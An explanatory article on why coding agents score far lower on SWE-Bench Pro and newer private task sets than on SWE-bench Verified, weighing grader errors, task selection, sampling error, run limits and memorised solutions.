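# Why coding agents score much lower on held-out and harder task sets

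## What do coding-agent benchmarks test, and how large are the drops between them?

A coding agent is a large language model that can read a software project's files, run commands and edit code, working through many steps without a person's help. The model by itself only produces text. The software that gives it tools, instructions and limits is called the scaffold, or harness. Researchers and companies compare coding agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with automatically checked answers. The usual score is the pass rate, the share of tasks an agent solves on a single attempt.

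Agents can score very differently on closely related benchmarks. In September 2025, the best agents had pass rates above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, then the standard test, and about 23% on SWE-Bench Pro, a new test with the same format and purpose. Sibling benchmarks are two task sets that people compare in this way. Looking at a single task makes it easier to see what could cause such a large gap.

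### From a bug report to a graded task

Both benchmarks derive from SWE-bench, which took its tasks from open-source projects. Such a project keeps its code and the history of every change in a repository, usually on GitHub. Users report bugs or request features by writing issues. Developers propose changes in pull requests, which the project's maintainers merge or reject. To build SWE-bench, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests, the small programs that run the code and check the results. Then they ran those tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

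In each task the repository stands as it was just before the fix. It is large, on average 3,010 files and 438,000 lines without the tests. The agent gets this code and the text of the issue, which averages 195 words. The issue text serves as the specification, meaning everything the agent learns from the task about what its code must do. Two further parts stay out of its sight. One is the reference patch, the code change that the human developers originally made. The other is the set of hidden tests, and these come in two kinds:

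- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' fix is in. They check that the agent has dealt with the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix. They check that the agent has not broken anything else.

An agent's patch gets credit only if it passes every test of both kinds. The grader does not compare the patch with the reference patch, so an agent can solve the problem in a different way.

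Whether a solution passes therefore depends on the tests, and often on very few of them. Only 40% of SWE-bench tasks have more than one fail-to-pass test, meaning a test that fails before the issue is fixed and passes afterward, although a median of 51 other tests check that existing functions still work. The hidden tests can reject a correct solution (a false negative), for instance because they expect an error message that isn't in the issue. They can also accept a wrong or incomplete solution (a false positive).

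OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example of a well-made task from sympy, a Python algebra library. The issue, titled "kernS: 'kern' referenced before assignment", contains a few lines of code that import the function kernS, which turns text into a formula, and call it on "(2*x)/(x-1)". It also shows the resulting crash, which happens because the function uses the variable kern before assigning it a value. The agent starts with this report and the sympy code of the time, and can tell from the import line which module to open. A competent agent would run the example to reproduce the crash, find which path through the function leaves kern without a value, edit the function, run the example again and submit.

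The grader then applies the agent's patch and runs the hidden tests. The key line checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. A patch that only suppressed the crash and made the function return nothing would fail this check. A patch that handled this formula correctly but broke another would pass it, but would fail the pass-to-pass tests if an older test covered the broken formula.

### The 500 tasks of Verified

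Claude 2, the best model in the original experiments by Jimenez and colleagues, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It had no tools and had to write a patch straight away, using files picked by a search program. By August 2024 the top agents had reached 20%, and OpenAI suspected that flaws in the tasks caused some of the remaining failures. It had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers per task. They marked 38.3% as having an underspecified issue text and 61.1% as having tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded any task in which at least one developer saw a serious flaw, 68.3% in all, and assembled SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

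OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored 33.2% on Verified and 16% on the full SWE-bench, a gap of 17 points with no change in the model. Verified's easier mix of tasks explains part of the gap. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were cleaner but narrow. Nearly half come from the web framework Django, and five repositories supply more than 80%, according to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025). The developers who screened the tasks estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for about nine in ten of them, and more than four hours for only three tasks. Most are bug fixes, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

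When model developers collect training data from the web, they pick up old issues from famous repositories. Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in that data. It makes memorisation possible, where a model recalls details of a particular task or its fix. Repository familiarity is a milder advantage. A model that learned Django's names, layout and conventions in training has a head start on Django tasks it has never seen.

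### What SWE-Bench Pro changed

Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, released SWE-Bench Pro as a harder successor with less risk of contamination. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, divided into three parts.

| Part | Tasks | Repositories | Who can see what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source | Anyone can download the tasks; Scale publishes scores |
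| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source | Scale keeps both tasks and scores to itself |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private, from startups | Scale keeps the tasks private and publishes scores |

A held-out set consists of tasks that are kept private or created after a model's training, so that the model cannot have seen them. Of the three sets, the commercial one fits this definition best. The 858 tasks that Scale itself labels "held-out" are private, but the code they come from is on the internet. For the open-source parts of the benchmark, Scale used code under copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a derived program to share its source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this legal deterrent to keep such code out of AI companies' training data, but it does not prevent a company from downloading the code.

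The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are much bigger than those in existing benchmarks. The average reference patch changes 107 lines across four files, while the conference version of *SWE-Bench Pro* gives 12 lines in a single file as typical of existing benchmarks. Deng and colleagues left out edits of ten lines or fewer and took at most 100 tasks from any one repository. The tasks also cover Go, JavaScript and TypeScript as well as Python.

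The specification grew as well. Human writers turned the original commit messages and discussions into a problem statement, added a list of requirements, and where necessary added an "interface" with the names of the functions and classes that the tests will call. In one task from Open Library, the Internet Archive's web catalogue of books, the agent must add Google Books as a fallback for books on which Amazon has no data. The requirements list four files to change and specify that if Google returns more than one match for a book number, the code must log a warning and skip the book. The interface gives the function name fetch_google_book and the file where it belongs, since a hidden test would reject a correct function with another name. This task is far larger than fixing the crash in kernS, but its instructions are also far more detailed, which should, if anything, have raised scores.

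### The fall of September 2025

Deng and colleagues ran all their models in one scaffold, SWE-agent. On the public set of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 23.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7%. Both had scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, nearly 50 points higher, but developers chose their own scaffolds and limits for those runs.

Both models scored lower again on the startups' code, GPT-5 at 14.9% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 17.8%. Their order reversed, but the 2.9-point gap is eight tasks out of 276, too few to rank them. The drop is better supported, because all five models that Deng and colleagues ran on both sets scored lower on the startups' code.

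### How quickly the gap moved

The same models scored higher than 23% when run with looser limits. In October 2025 Scale AI disclosed that it had capped the paper's runs at $2 and 50 steps per task. With no cost cap and 250 steps, GPT-5 rose to 36.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller Anthropic model, rose from 17.6% to 42.7%, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* project page.

In February 2026, OpenAI gave up on Verified, which it called "increasingly contaminated", and recommended Pro instead in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. About five months later, it reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that newer models had raised the best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the same document, it withdrew its support for Pro because it judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken.

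In September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 89.9% on the public set, according to a compilation of developers' self-reported scores by Morph, a company that sells AI coding services. The compilation also includes some models' scores on both Verified and Pro. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on Verified and 80.0% on Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% and 69.2%, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 85.2% and 63.2%. For these models the gap had shrunk to between 15 and 22 points.

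A month later, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a repaired version of the public set with 642 tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of them and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%. These scores reflect both better models and better tasks. The published results don't include GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, so we can't tell how much the repairs alone would have raised the 2025 scores.

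Scale's own leaderboards for the original tasks show scores rising more slowly, partly because they lack most of the newest models. On October 22, 2026, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page for the public board listed Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 first at 61.5%, with a margin of error of about three points, and GPT-5.4 second at 59.1%. Muse Spark 1.1 also led the commercial board at 51.5%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 47.1%, according to scores Morph copied on September 14, 2026. The table compares these 2026 results with those from 2025. Within each row, Scale used the same scaffold for both sets.

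| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |
| Muse Spark (2026) | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (2026) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |

Scores on both sets more than doubled, and the gap between them in percentage points did not shrink. As a share of the public score, the gap did shrink for the leaders, from over a third for GPT-5 to about a sixth for Muse Spark 1.1. The margins of error on the private commercial set run to about six points for the 2026 models, so the small gap for Claude Opus 4.6 could be chance, while the one for GPT-5.4 is hard to explain that way. The far larger drops in some older rows of the two boards are misleading. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scores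 42.7% on the public board and 9.1% on the commercial one, but the public score comes from the rerun with generous limits, while the commercial score is the same as in the original paper.

Agents can still score much lower on new task sets. In September 2026, the company Specific Labs published ten tasks from private code it had licensed from working businesses, on matters such as billing and tax. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's scaffold Claude Code, came first with 38.8%. The same model had solved 99.1% of the repaired Pro tasks in that scaffold. Ten tasks are too few to measure the difference precisely, but a drop of about 60 points is larger than the one that drew so much attention in 2025.

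A gap of nearly 50 points between Verified and Pro thus closed within about a year. Deng and colleagues interpreted it as a "critical gap between current agent capabilities and the demands of real-world development", but the two scores have other possible explanations. The score on Verified may have been too high because of memorisation or repository familiarity. The score on Pro may have been too low because of incomplete specifications, false negatives or tight limits on the runs. Or both scores may have been sound, and Pro's tasks were longer than agents could manage in 2025. In that case the most relevant measure is an agent's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Almost everything about the tasks differs between the two benchmarks, so comparing their scores cannot show which explanation is right. That requires an ablation, an experiment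 that changes or removes one factor, holds the rest fixed and measures the effect on the score.

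## How can one drop be divided among several causes?

SWE-bench Verified and the public set of SWE-Bench Pro differ in at least seven ways that could each affect scores. The last column of the table shows whether each difference probably raised or lowered scores on Pro in 2025.

| What differs | Verified | Pro, public set | Probable effect on Pro scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories and licences | 12 repositories, nearly half the tasks from Django; mostly permissive licences | 11 repositories, at most 100 tasks each; copyleft licences | Lower, if familiarity helps |
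| Languages | Python | Python, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript | Lower for many models |
| Task dates | Half the issues from 2020 or earlier | Fixes older than the models tested in 2026 | Unclear |
| Size of change | One or two lines in 161 of 500 tasks | At least ten lines, 107 on average | Lower |
| Specification | The issue as a user wrote it | Rewritten issue, requirements, function names | Higher |
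| Hidden tests | The project's tests, after screening for OpenAI | The project's tests, after screening for Scale AI | Either way |
| Scaffold and limits | The model developer's choice | SWE-agent, 50 steps, $2 per task | Lower |

Many combinations of these seven effects would produce the same drop of nearly 50 points. If the fuller specification raised scores, the other differences together may have lowered them by more than that. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, give a small mathematical example of the same problem, in which changes to two different parts of the data change a prediction model's error by exactly the same amount. No analysis of the error alone could show which part had changed.

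### What a faulty grader does to a score

Grading errors don't take the same number of points off every score. Let p be the share of tasks that an agent truly solves, b the false-negative rate (the share of correct solutions that the hidden tests reject) and a the false-positive rate (the share of wrong solutions that they accept). Then:

observed pass rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

The term p(1 − b) is the share of tasks with correct solutions that pass, and (1 − p)a is the share with wrong solutions that pass. Suppose the tests reject 20% of correct solutions (b = 0.20) and accept 5% of wrong ones (a = 0.05). An agent that truly solves 60% of the tasks scores 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.50, ten points below its true rate. An agent that truly solves 25% scores 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 0.24, and loses about one point. The stronger agent loses more because the tests reject more of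 its correct solutions. With these error rates, a perfect agent would score 80%, and an agent that truly solves less than 20% of the tasks would score above its true rate.

About one in fifteen of the weaker agent's failures is really a correct solution, compared with about one in four of the stronger agent's. This fits the remark by Dan and colleagues that flaws in the tasks explain a growing share of the remaining failures as agents get better.

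Different graders can also create a gap between an agent's scores on two benchmarks when its ability is the same on both. Suppose an agent truly solves 60% of the tasks on each, and the false-positive rate is 0.05 on each. If the false-negative rate is 0.05 on one benchmark and 0.40 on the other, the scores are 59% and 38%. Anyone who saw only the scores would probably conclude that the second benchmark was harder.

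The formula simplifies by using one average error rate for all agents. In practice, some tasks reject nearly every correct solution and many reject none, so b depends on which tasks an agent can solve.

### Why the shares depend on the order

Even if we knew the exact effect of every cause, there would be no single correct way to divide up the lost points. Suppose an agent scores 80% on an old benchmark. A new benchmark has longer tasks, which halve the score, and tighter limits, which multiply it by 0.6. The agent now scores 0.80 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 24%, a loss of 56 points.

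| Order of subtraction | Points lost to longer tasks | Points lost to tighter limits |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks first (80 → 40 → 24) | 40 | 16 |
| Tighter limits first (80 → 48 → 24) | 24 | 32 |
| Average of the two orders | 32 | 24 |

Both orders are valid. Tighter limits remove 40% of the remaining successes, so they lower the score by more points when it starts higher. One researcher could correctly measure their effect as 32 points on the old benchmark, and another could correctly measure it as 16 points on the new one. Adding the effects of both causes, each measured on the old benchmark, gives 72 points, which is more than the whole drop. So the effects reported in separate studies of coding agents need not add up to the gap between Verified and Pro.

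The average over all orders is called the Shapley value, after a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. Zhang and colleagues use it to divide a model's drop in performance among several changes in its data. The shares always add up to the total drop, but they are set by convention and don't predict the effect of removing just one cause.

It also needs a score for every combination of old and new conditions, which means 128 scores for the seven differences in the table. Zhang and colleagues estimate the missing scores by giving some of the old cases more weight than others. They must know how the variables influence one another, and the old data must contain every kind of case that occurs in the new data. Verified has no TypeScript tasks, so no weighting of its 500 tasks can represent the TypeScript tasks in Pro.

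### Experiments that isolate one cause

In a paired ablation, the same agent attempts the same tasks twice with one factor changed, so the difficulty of the tasks cancels out. Scale AI's rerun of GPT-5 with looser limits comes close to this design, although it relaxed the cost cap and the step limit together. A paired ablation measures a factor's effect with everything else as it was in that experiment, so the share of the drop assigned to each factor can still depend on the order in which the factors are changed. It also can't isolate some factors, such as task length, because a task made ten times longer is no longer the same task.

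Changing one feature of a task can also change another. Researchers often test for memorisation by renaming every function and variable in a task and taking a lower score as a sign that the model had been recalling the original. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) checked this test on TLA+, a language for describing how a computer system may behave. On 90 tasks, renaming lowered the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.8% to 21.3%.

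Most of that fall came from the grader, which checked the model's answer for particular names that many task descriptions never mentioned. On the original tasks, a model could sometimes guess a conventional name such as TypeOK. After renaming, the grader required a random string such as Octvcq, which no model could guess. Bisharat and colleagues then graded the same answers by how the described system behaved, whatever its parts were called. The pass rates became 38.4% on the original tasks and 35.3% on the renamed ones, which reduced the fall from 10.4 points to 3.1, small enough to be due to chance.

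Grading the same answers again keeps the agent's work fixed, so any change in the score comes from the grading. But it can't show what the agent would have written if the instructions had been clearer, since that takes a new run. The new grader may also be wrong. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write stricter tests for Verified. They checked all 500 tasks by hand and corrected 53 of the new test sets, which had demanded details specific to the reference patch. They re-graded only patches that had passed the original tests, so they could find false positives but not false negatives, and scores could only go down.

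Even with a fair grader, new names may simply be harder to work with. A difference-in-differences design deals with this by making the same change to two groups of tasks, only one of which the model could have memorised:

effect of memory = (fall on seen tasks) − (fall on unseen tasks)

To know which tasks a model had seen, Bisharat and colleagues split their tasks into halves and trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a small open model, each on a different half. Every task was then familiar to one copy and new to the other. Graded by behaviour, renaming cut scores by about 8 points on seen tasks, and under the usual test that whole drop would count as memorisation. But renaming also cut scores by 4.9 points on unseen tasks, where memory of the task plays no part. The difference was 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 7.3, so the effect of memory on the pass rate may have been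 zero.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows exactly what a coding agent's model has seen, so researchers usually go by whether a task is older or newer than the model. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the repositories both in tasks from SWE-bench Verified and in tasks newer than the model.

This design's weak point is its assumption that, without memory, both groups would have lost the same number of points. Suppose a disguise makes an agent fail a fifth of the tasks it would otherwise have solved, whether old or new. Its pass rate would fall from 50% to 40% on old tasks and from 20% to 16% on new ones. The difference in differences would be 6 points even though the agent had memorised nothing. This matters for Chen and colleagues, whose agent solved far fewer of the new tasks than of the old ones before the disguise. Their disguise also removes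 the advantages of both remembering the particular task and knowing the repository, so the result can't separate the two.

### Tasks chosen because models fail them

The way people choose tasks can produce a drop by itself. Dan and colleagues built a "Hard" split from their repaired version of Pro. A task qualified if at least two of five model families failed it. Experts removed three of the 54 candidates, leaving 51. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solves 94.9% of the full 642 tasks but only 58.8% (30 of 51) of the Hard ones.

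The 51 tasks in the Hard split are part of the full set of 642, and the agent ran in the same scaffold, so Gemini's 36-point fall does not come from a new benchmark or scaffold. Gemini failed 33 of the 642 tasks, and the Hard split contains 21 of those. It solved 98% of the other 591 tasks. If a model's own failures help to choose the tasks, its score must fall. Other models' scores also fall to the extent that they find the same tasks hard. Claude Opus 5's score fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

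When a hard subset is made of tasks that agents failed, some of those failures are bad luck. An agent with a 90% chance of solving each of 100 equally hard tasks would fail about ten. It would score zero on a "hard" set made of those ten if the original run were counted, but would solve about nine of them in a new run. A fair score on a hard subset therefore has to come from new runs. For the Hard split, the engineers also edited the instructions of 39 of the 51 tasks after choosing them, so some tasks may have qualified because of flaws that are no longer there.

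Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Yu and colleagues applied their stricter tests to 150 Pro tasks, all drawn from those that at least one agent had passed. Scores on a task that no agent has passed can't fall under stricter tests, so leaving such tasks out makes the average loss larger. The loss of 16.5 points on these 150 tasks is therefore not comparable with the loss of 14.6 points on all of Verified.

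Selection effects can be large, as a well-known case from image recognition shows. When researchers built ImageNet-v2, a close copy of the labelled photograph set ImageNet, the accuracy of image models fell by 11.7 points. The researchers had matched new photographs to old ones by the share of annotators who agreed with the label. But they asked only about ten annotators per photograph, so some unclear photographs scored high by chance, and the pool of new candidates contained more unclear photographs. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) asked 40 annotators about each photograph and found agreement of 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained. Matching tasks from Verified and Pro by a rough measure of difficulty, such as a developer's guess at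 the time needed, risks the same error.

### How much could be chance

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks its makers could have chosen, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas. For a pass rate s on n independent tasks, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of s. The table applies these formulas to four task-set sizes common in research on coding agents.

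| Tasks | Margin at a pass rate of 50% | Margin at a pass rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 points | ±11.1 points |
| 110 | ±9.3 points | ±7.5 points |
| 276 | ±5.9 points | ±4.7 points |
| 731 | ±3.6 points | ±2.9 points |

The drop from Verified to Pro is far too large to be sampling error. Scores drop further from Pro's public set to the startups' code, and for the 2025 models the margin of error on that drop is about 5 points. GPT-5's drop of 8.4 points is clearly larger, but Claude Opus 4.1's drop of 4.9 points could be chance if we looked at this model alone.

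Comparisons on the same tasks can detect much smaller effects, because two runs tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Dan and colleagues ran Kimi K3 in two scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode, on all 642 tasks of the repaired Pro. It solved 96.0% in Pi and 97.7% in OpenCode. If these scores came from two separate sets of 642 tasks, the 1.7-point difference would have a margin of error of about 1.9 points, so we couldn't distinguish it from zero. But the outcomes differed on only 23 tasks, 17 of which the model solved only in OpenCode. Pairing the results by task gives an interval of 0.3 to 3.2 points, which excludes zero.

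All these margins assume that the tasks are independent, but tasks from the same repository are not. Miller recommends a "clustered" standard error for questions that come in groups. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered error was three times as large as the simple one. Pro's 731 public tasks come from only 11 repositories, and Deng and colleagues found that some models solved more than half the tasks in certain repositories, while every model solved fewer than 10% in others. If an agent's pass rates across repositories had a standard deviation of 15 points, its average over 11 randomly chosen repositories would have a margin of about 9 points, compared with 3.6 in the table.

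## How much do memorised tasks raise scores on older benchmarks?

Nearly every task in SWE-bench is old enough for a current model to have met its solution in training. In 2024, Aleithan and colleagues found that 94% of the issues predated the training cutoffs of the most common models, the dates at which developers stopped collecting data for them. StarCoder, an open model for code, allows a direct check because its training data is public. Zhou and colleagues searched that data and found 10.6% of the Verified tasks in it. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) cite both results in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*

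Outsiders can't search the training data of GPT-5 or Claude, so they test the finished models for memorised tasks. These tests can show that a model has seen a task, but not whether that raised its score, because the agent might have solved the task anyway or might fail it despite what it remembers.

### What a model can remember

One Verified task concerns Django's login code. Its issue asks that `ModelBackend.authenticate()` make no database query when the username is missing. A model could remember any of the following:

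- The text of the issue. This is worth little in a benchmark run, since the agent receives the issue anyway.
- The file to edit, `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`. This saves a search, though a short one, because the issue names the class.
- The logic of the fix, which is to leave the function early when there is nothing to look up. An agent that remembers this can skip the diagnosis.
- The patch word for word, including the new line `if username is None or password is None:`. This is enough to pass.

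A model may also remember a detail that the hidden tests require but the issue omits, such as the name of a new parameter, and that detail can decide whether the agent passes.

### Questioning models about the tasks

In February 2026 OpenAI reported a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about Verified tasks. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, reference patch and tests, and had up to 15 turns to get this information from the other model. It could reword its questions, change the model's instructions and write the opening words of the model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the answer contained. Because GPT-5 could have given the answers away, a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

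All three models reproduced parts of the patch or the task text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the login fix above from the task's ID and half a sentence of the issue. Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of another Django task and returned details of the issue and the exact fix, a small change to the pattern that checks usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment and four lines of code that a patch to the astronomy library astropy had deleted.

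The Claude example doesn't prove that the model had seen the solution. The comment and the code were part of astropy before the fix, so a model could have learned them from the library. OpenAI also doesn't report what share of tasks each model could recall, so the probe shows that contamination exists but can't be used to estimate how many points it adds to scores.

The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model produced a complete reference patch. Comparing the benchmarks on complete patches is somewhat unfair to Verified, because Pro's patches are much longer, which makes them much harder to reproduce exactly from memory.

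Chen and colleagues tested how many Verified tasks each model could recall. Human experts split each issue into pieces, ordered from broad to specific, and revealed them to the model round by round. The model started with the task's ID and a few pieces, and it never saw the repository, the patch or the tests. After each round, the experts checked its answer for correct details that had not yet appeared in the prompt. They sorted the results into no recall, recall of files or function names, recall of the repair logic, and recall of the patch or tests. Every model showed what Chen and colleagues call clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled part of the patch or tests on more than 18%.

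The 65% probably overstates memorisation, because it includes tasks on which the model only named the right file or function. A model trained on a lot of Django code can often guess those from part of an issue. The test covered only Verified, so it doesn't show how often the model would guess correctly on issues it had not seen, and those guesses can't be subtracted from the 65%. The 18% is harder to explain by guessing.

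### Looking for copied code

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) measured verbatim copying and used comparison sets. In its function reproduction test, the model receives the issue and the relevant source file without the functions that the reference patch changes. The model has to write all the missing functions in one go. The score is the share of five-token sequences in the model's functions that also occur in the developers' version. A token is a word or part of a word.

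| Model | Verified | Rest of SWE-bench | Newer issues, same repositories | Other popular Python repositories | C# repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 34.9% | 28.7% | 18.2% | 13.9% | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.6% | 26.2% | 16.5% | 11.7% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3% | 7.9% | 6.1% | 6.0% | 11.5% |
| o3-mini | 3.6% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 9.8% |

Claude Opus 4's overlap on SWE-bench Verified is almost twice its overlap on newer issues from the same repositories. Familiarity with the repositories can't easily explain this difference, because both sets of issues come from them. The difference may understate how much the model memorised, because most of the newer issues postdate the collection of SWE-bench in 2023 but may predate the training of Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

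Factors other than memorisation could also raise the overlap on Verified. OpenAI's reviewers had selected its tasks for clear issue texts, and an issue sometimes contains its own solution, which a model can copy without having memorised it. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a finding by Aleithan and colleagues that for about a third of successful SWE-bench patches, the issue or its comments contained the solution. The C# column also shows that some overlap is ordinary. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini matched more of the developers' code there than on Verified, perhaps because C# code contains more standard phrases.

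A fix leaves most of a removed function unchanged, so a model can score well by remembering the repository as it was before the fix. Liang and colleagues checked whether the models' functions were closer to the fixed version or to the buggy one. On Verified, the Claude models' functions were a few points closer to the fixed version than to the buggy one, while on the newer issues most models' functions were closer to the buggy one. One would expect this difference if the models had memorised the old fixes, or if they had worked out more of the Verified fixes, which are easier.

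The paper's prefix completion test leaves out the issue, so solutions given there can't affect the result. The model sees only the lines of code that precede a change and has to continue them. A task counts as compromised if at least one of the continuations matches the developers' new code exactly. The share of Verified tasks compromised ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude Opus 4, with the GPT-4 models between 17% and 18.5%. The test has no comparison set, and an exact match on a one-line change can be luck.

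The models rank differently on the two tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more overlap than GPT-4.1 on whole functions (15.0% against 8.3%) but completed fewer changes exactly (12.1% against 17.4%). I would be wary of reading either number as the share of tasks a model has memorised.

### When memory decides the result

Better evidence of an effect on scores comes from tasks that should be very hard for an agent to solve without memorisation. OpenAI had identified a group of Verified tasks as almost impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, from Django, the hidden tests use a new parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter may have appeared around Django 4.1 or 4.2. It then added the parameter, assuming that the hidden tests would check for new behaviour.

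If memory explains all 31 successes, it raised GPT-5.2's score by 31 out of 500, or 6.2 points. The figure could be lower if some of those successes were good guesses at a conventional name, or higher if memory also helped on ordinary tasks. The `edit_only` case shows that memorisation can be hard to distinguish from familiarity with a repository. GPT-5.2 seems to have remembered Django's release notes, which any developer who follows Django might also know.

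A rough calculation for a stronger model gives a similar figure. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed and judged 82 of them (59.4%) so flawed that even a very capable solver would rarely pass. An agent that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, so it must have passed at least 51 of the flawed tasks, which added about ten points to its score. The model may have memorised solutions or guessed well, or the auditors may have been too pessimistic about what could be guessed.

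In both calculations, memorisation raises scores on tasks whose tests unfairly reject correct solutions. This partly offsets those false negatives, so Verified would understate the ability of a model that hadn't memorised the tasks. Remembering names helps less on Pro, because its tasks supply the names that the tests call.

However, models often fail tasks that they remember something about. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, failed 53.2% of the tasks in Verified and showed signs of leakage on more than 65%, so both must be true of at least 18% of the tasks. In the controlled experiment by Bisharat and colleagues, memory may have added nothing to the pass rate. OpenAI says it found that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, but it doesn't say by how much.

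### Scores without the suspect tasks

Another approach is to remove the tasks that a model seems to have memorised and calculate its score on the rest. How far the score falls depends on the share of tasks removed, c, and on the agent's pass rates on the flagged tasks and on the remaining ones:

fall in score = c × (pass rate on flagged tasks − pass rate on the rest)

Suppose a screen flags 10% of a benchmark's tasks as possibly memorised, and the agent passes 90% of those and 70% of the others. Its score is 72%, and removing the flagged tasks lowers it to 70%. This two-point drop matches the effect of memory only if the flagged tasks are about as hard as the rest, so that the agent would have passed about 70% of them without memory. If it would have passed only 20% of them, memory added seven points to the score, and if it would have passed 85%, memory added half a point.

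*BenchChecker* (2026) applies this method to the ten best submissions on the Verified leaderboard. Without the contaminated tasks, pass rates fell by up to 11.8% of their original value, which would be about nine points for an agent that solves 75% of the tasks. They fell by less than 10% on tasks that developers expected to take under an hour, but by more than 20% on tasks expected to take one to four hours. A plausible reason is that agents solve most short tasks without relying on memory, so memory can add little. The longer group contains only a few dozen tasks, so its figures are less certain.

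On Multi-SWE-bench, a version of the benchmark in other programming languages, the largest fall was 55.9%. *BenchChecker* attributes this to harder tasks and to submissions that used older models. If that is right, solutions in training data raise scores more on a hard benchmark than on an easy one. This matters for Pro too, because its public tasks have been online since September 2025.

In the system card (technical report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described its own screen for memorised solutions. A Claude model compared each patch with the reference patch and estimated the probability of memorisation. It looked for signs such as identical code where other approaches were possible, or the same distinctive comments. Anthropic instructed it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program checked for copied comments. A task counted as suspect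 if any attempt by any of the models triggered either check.

At Anthropic's reference setting, the memorisation screen removed between 8% and 15% of the tasks in each of SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. Before the screen, Claude Mythos Preview led Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on Verified, 24.4 on Pro and 9.5 on Multilingual. Removing the flagged tasks reduced these leads by at most 3.5 points, so memorisation of those tasks explains only part of the newer model's advantage.

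This result measures one model's lead over another, which would be the same if memory had raised both scores by ten points. Even the 3.5 points may not all come from memory. The older model did worse on the flagged tasks than on the rest, which suggests that they are harder, and a stronger model tends to have a bigger lead on harder tasks. Anthropic still thinks Claude Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the flagged tasks.

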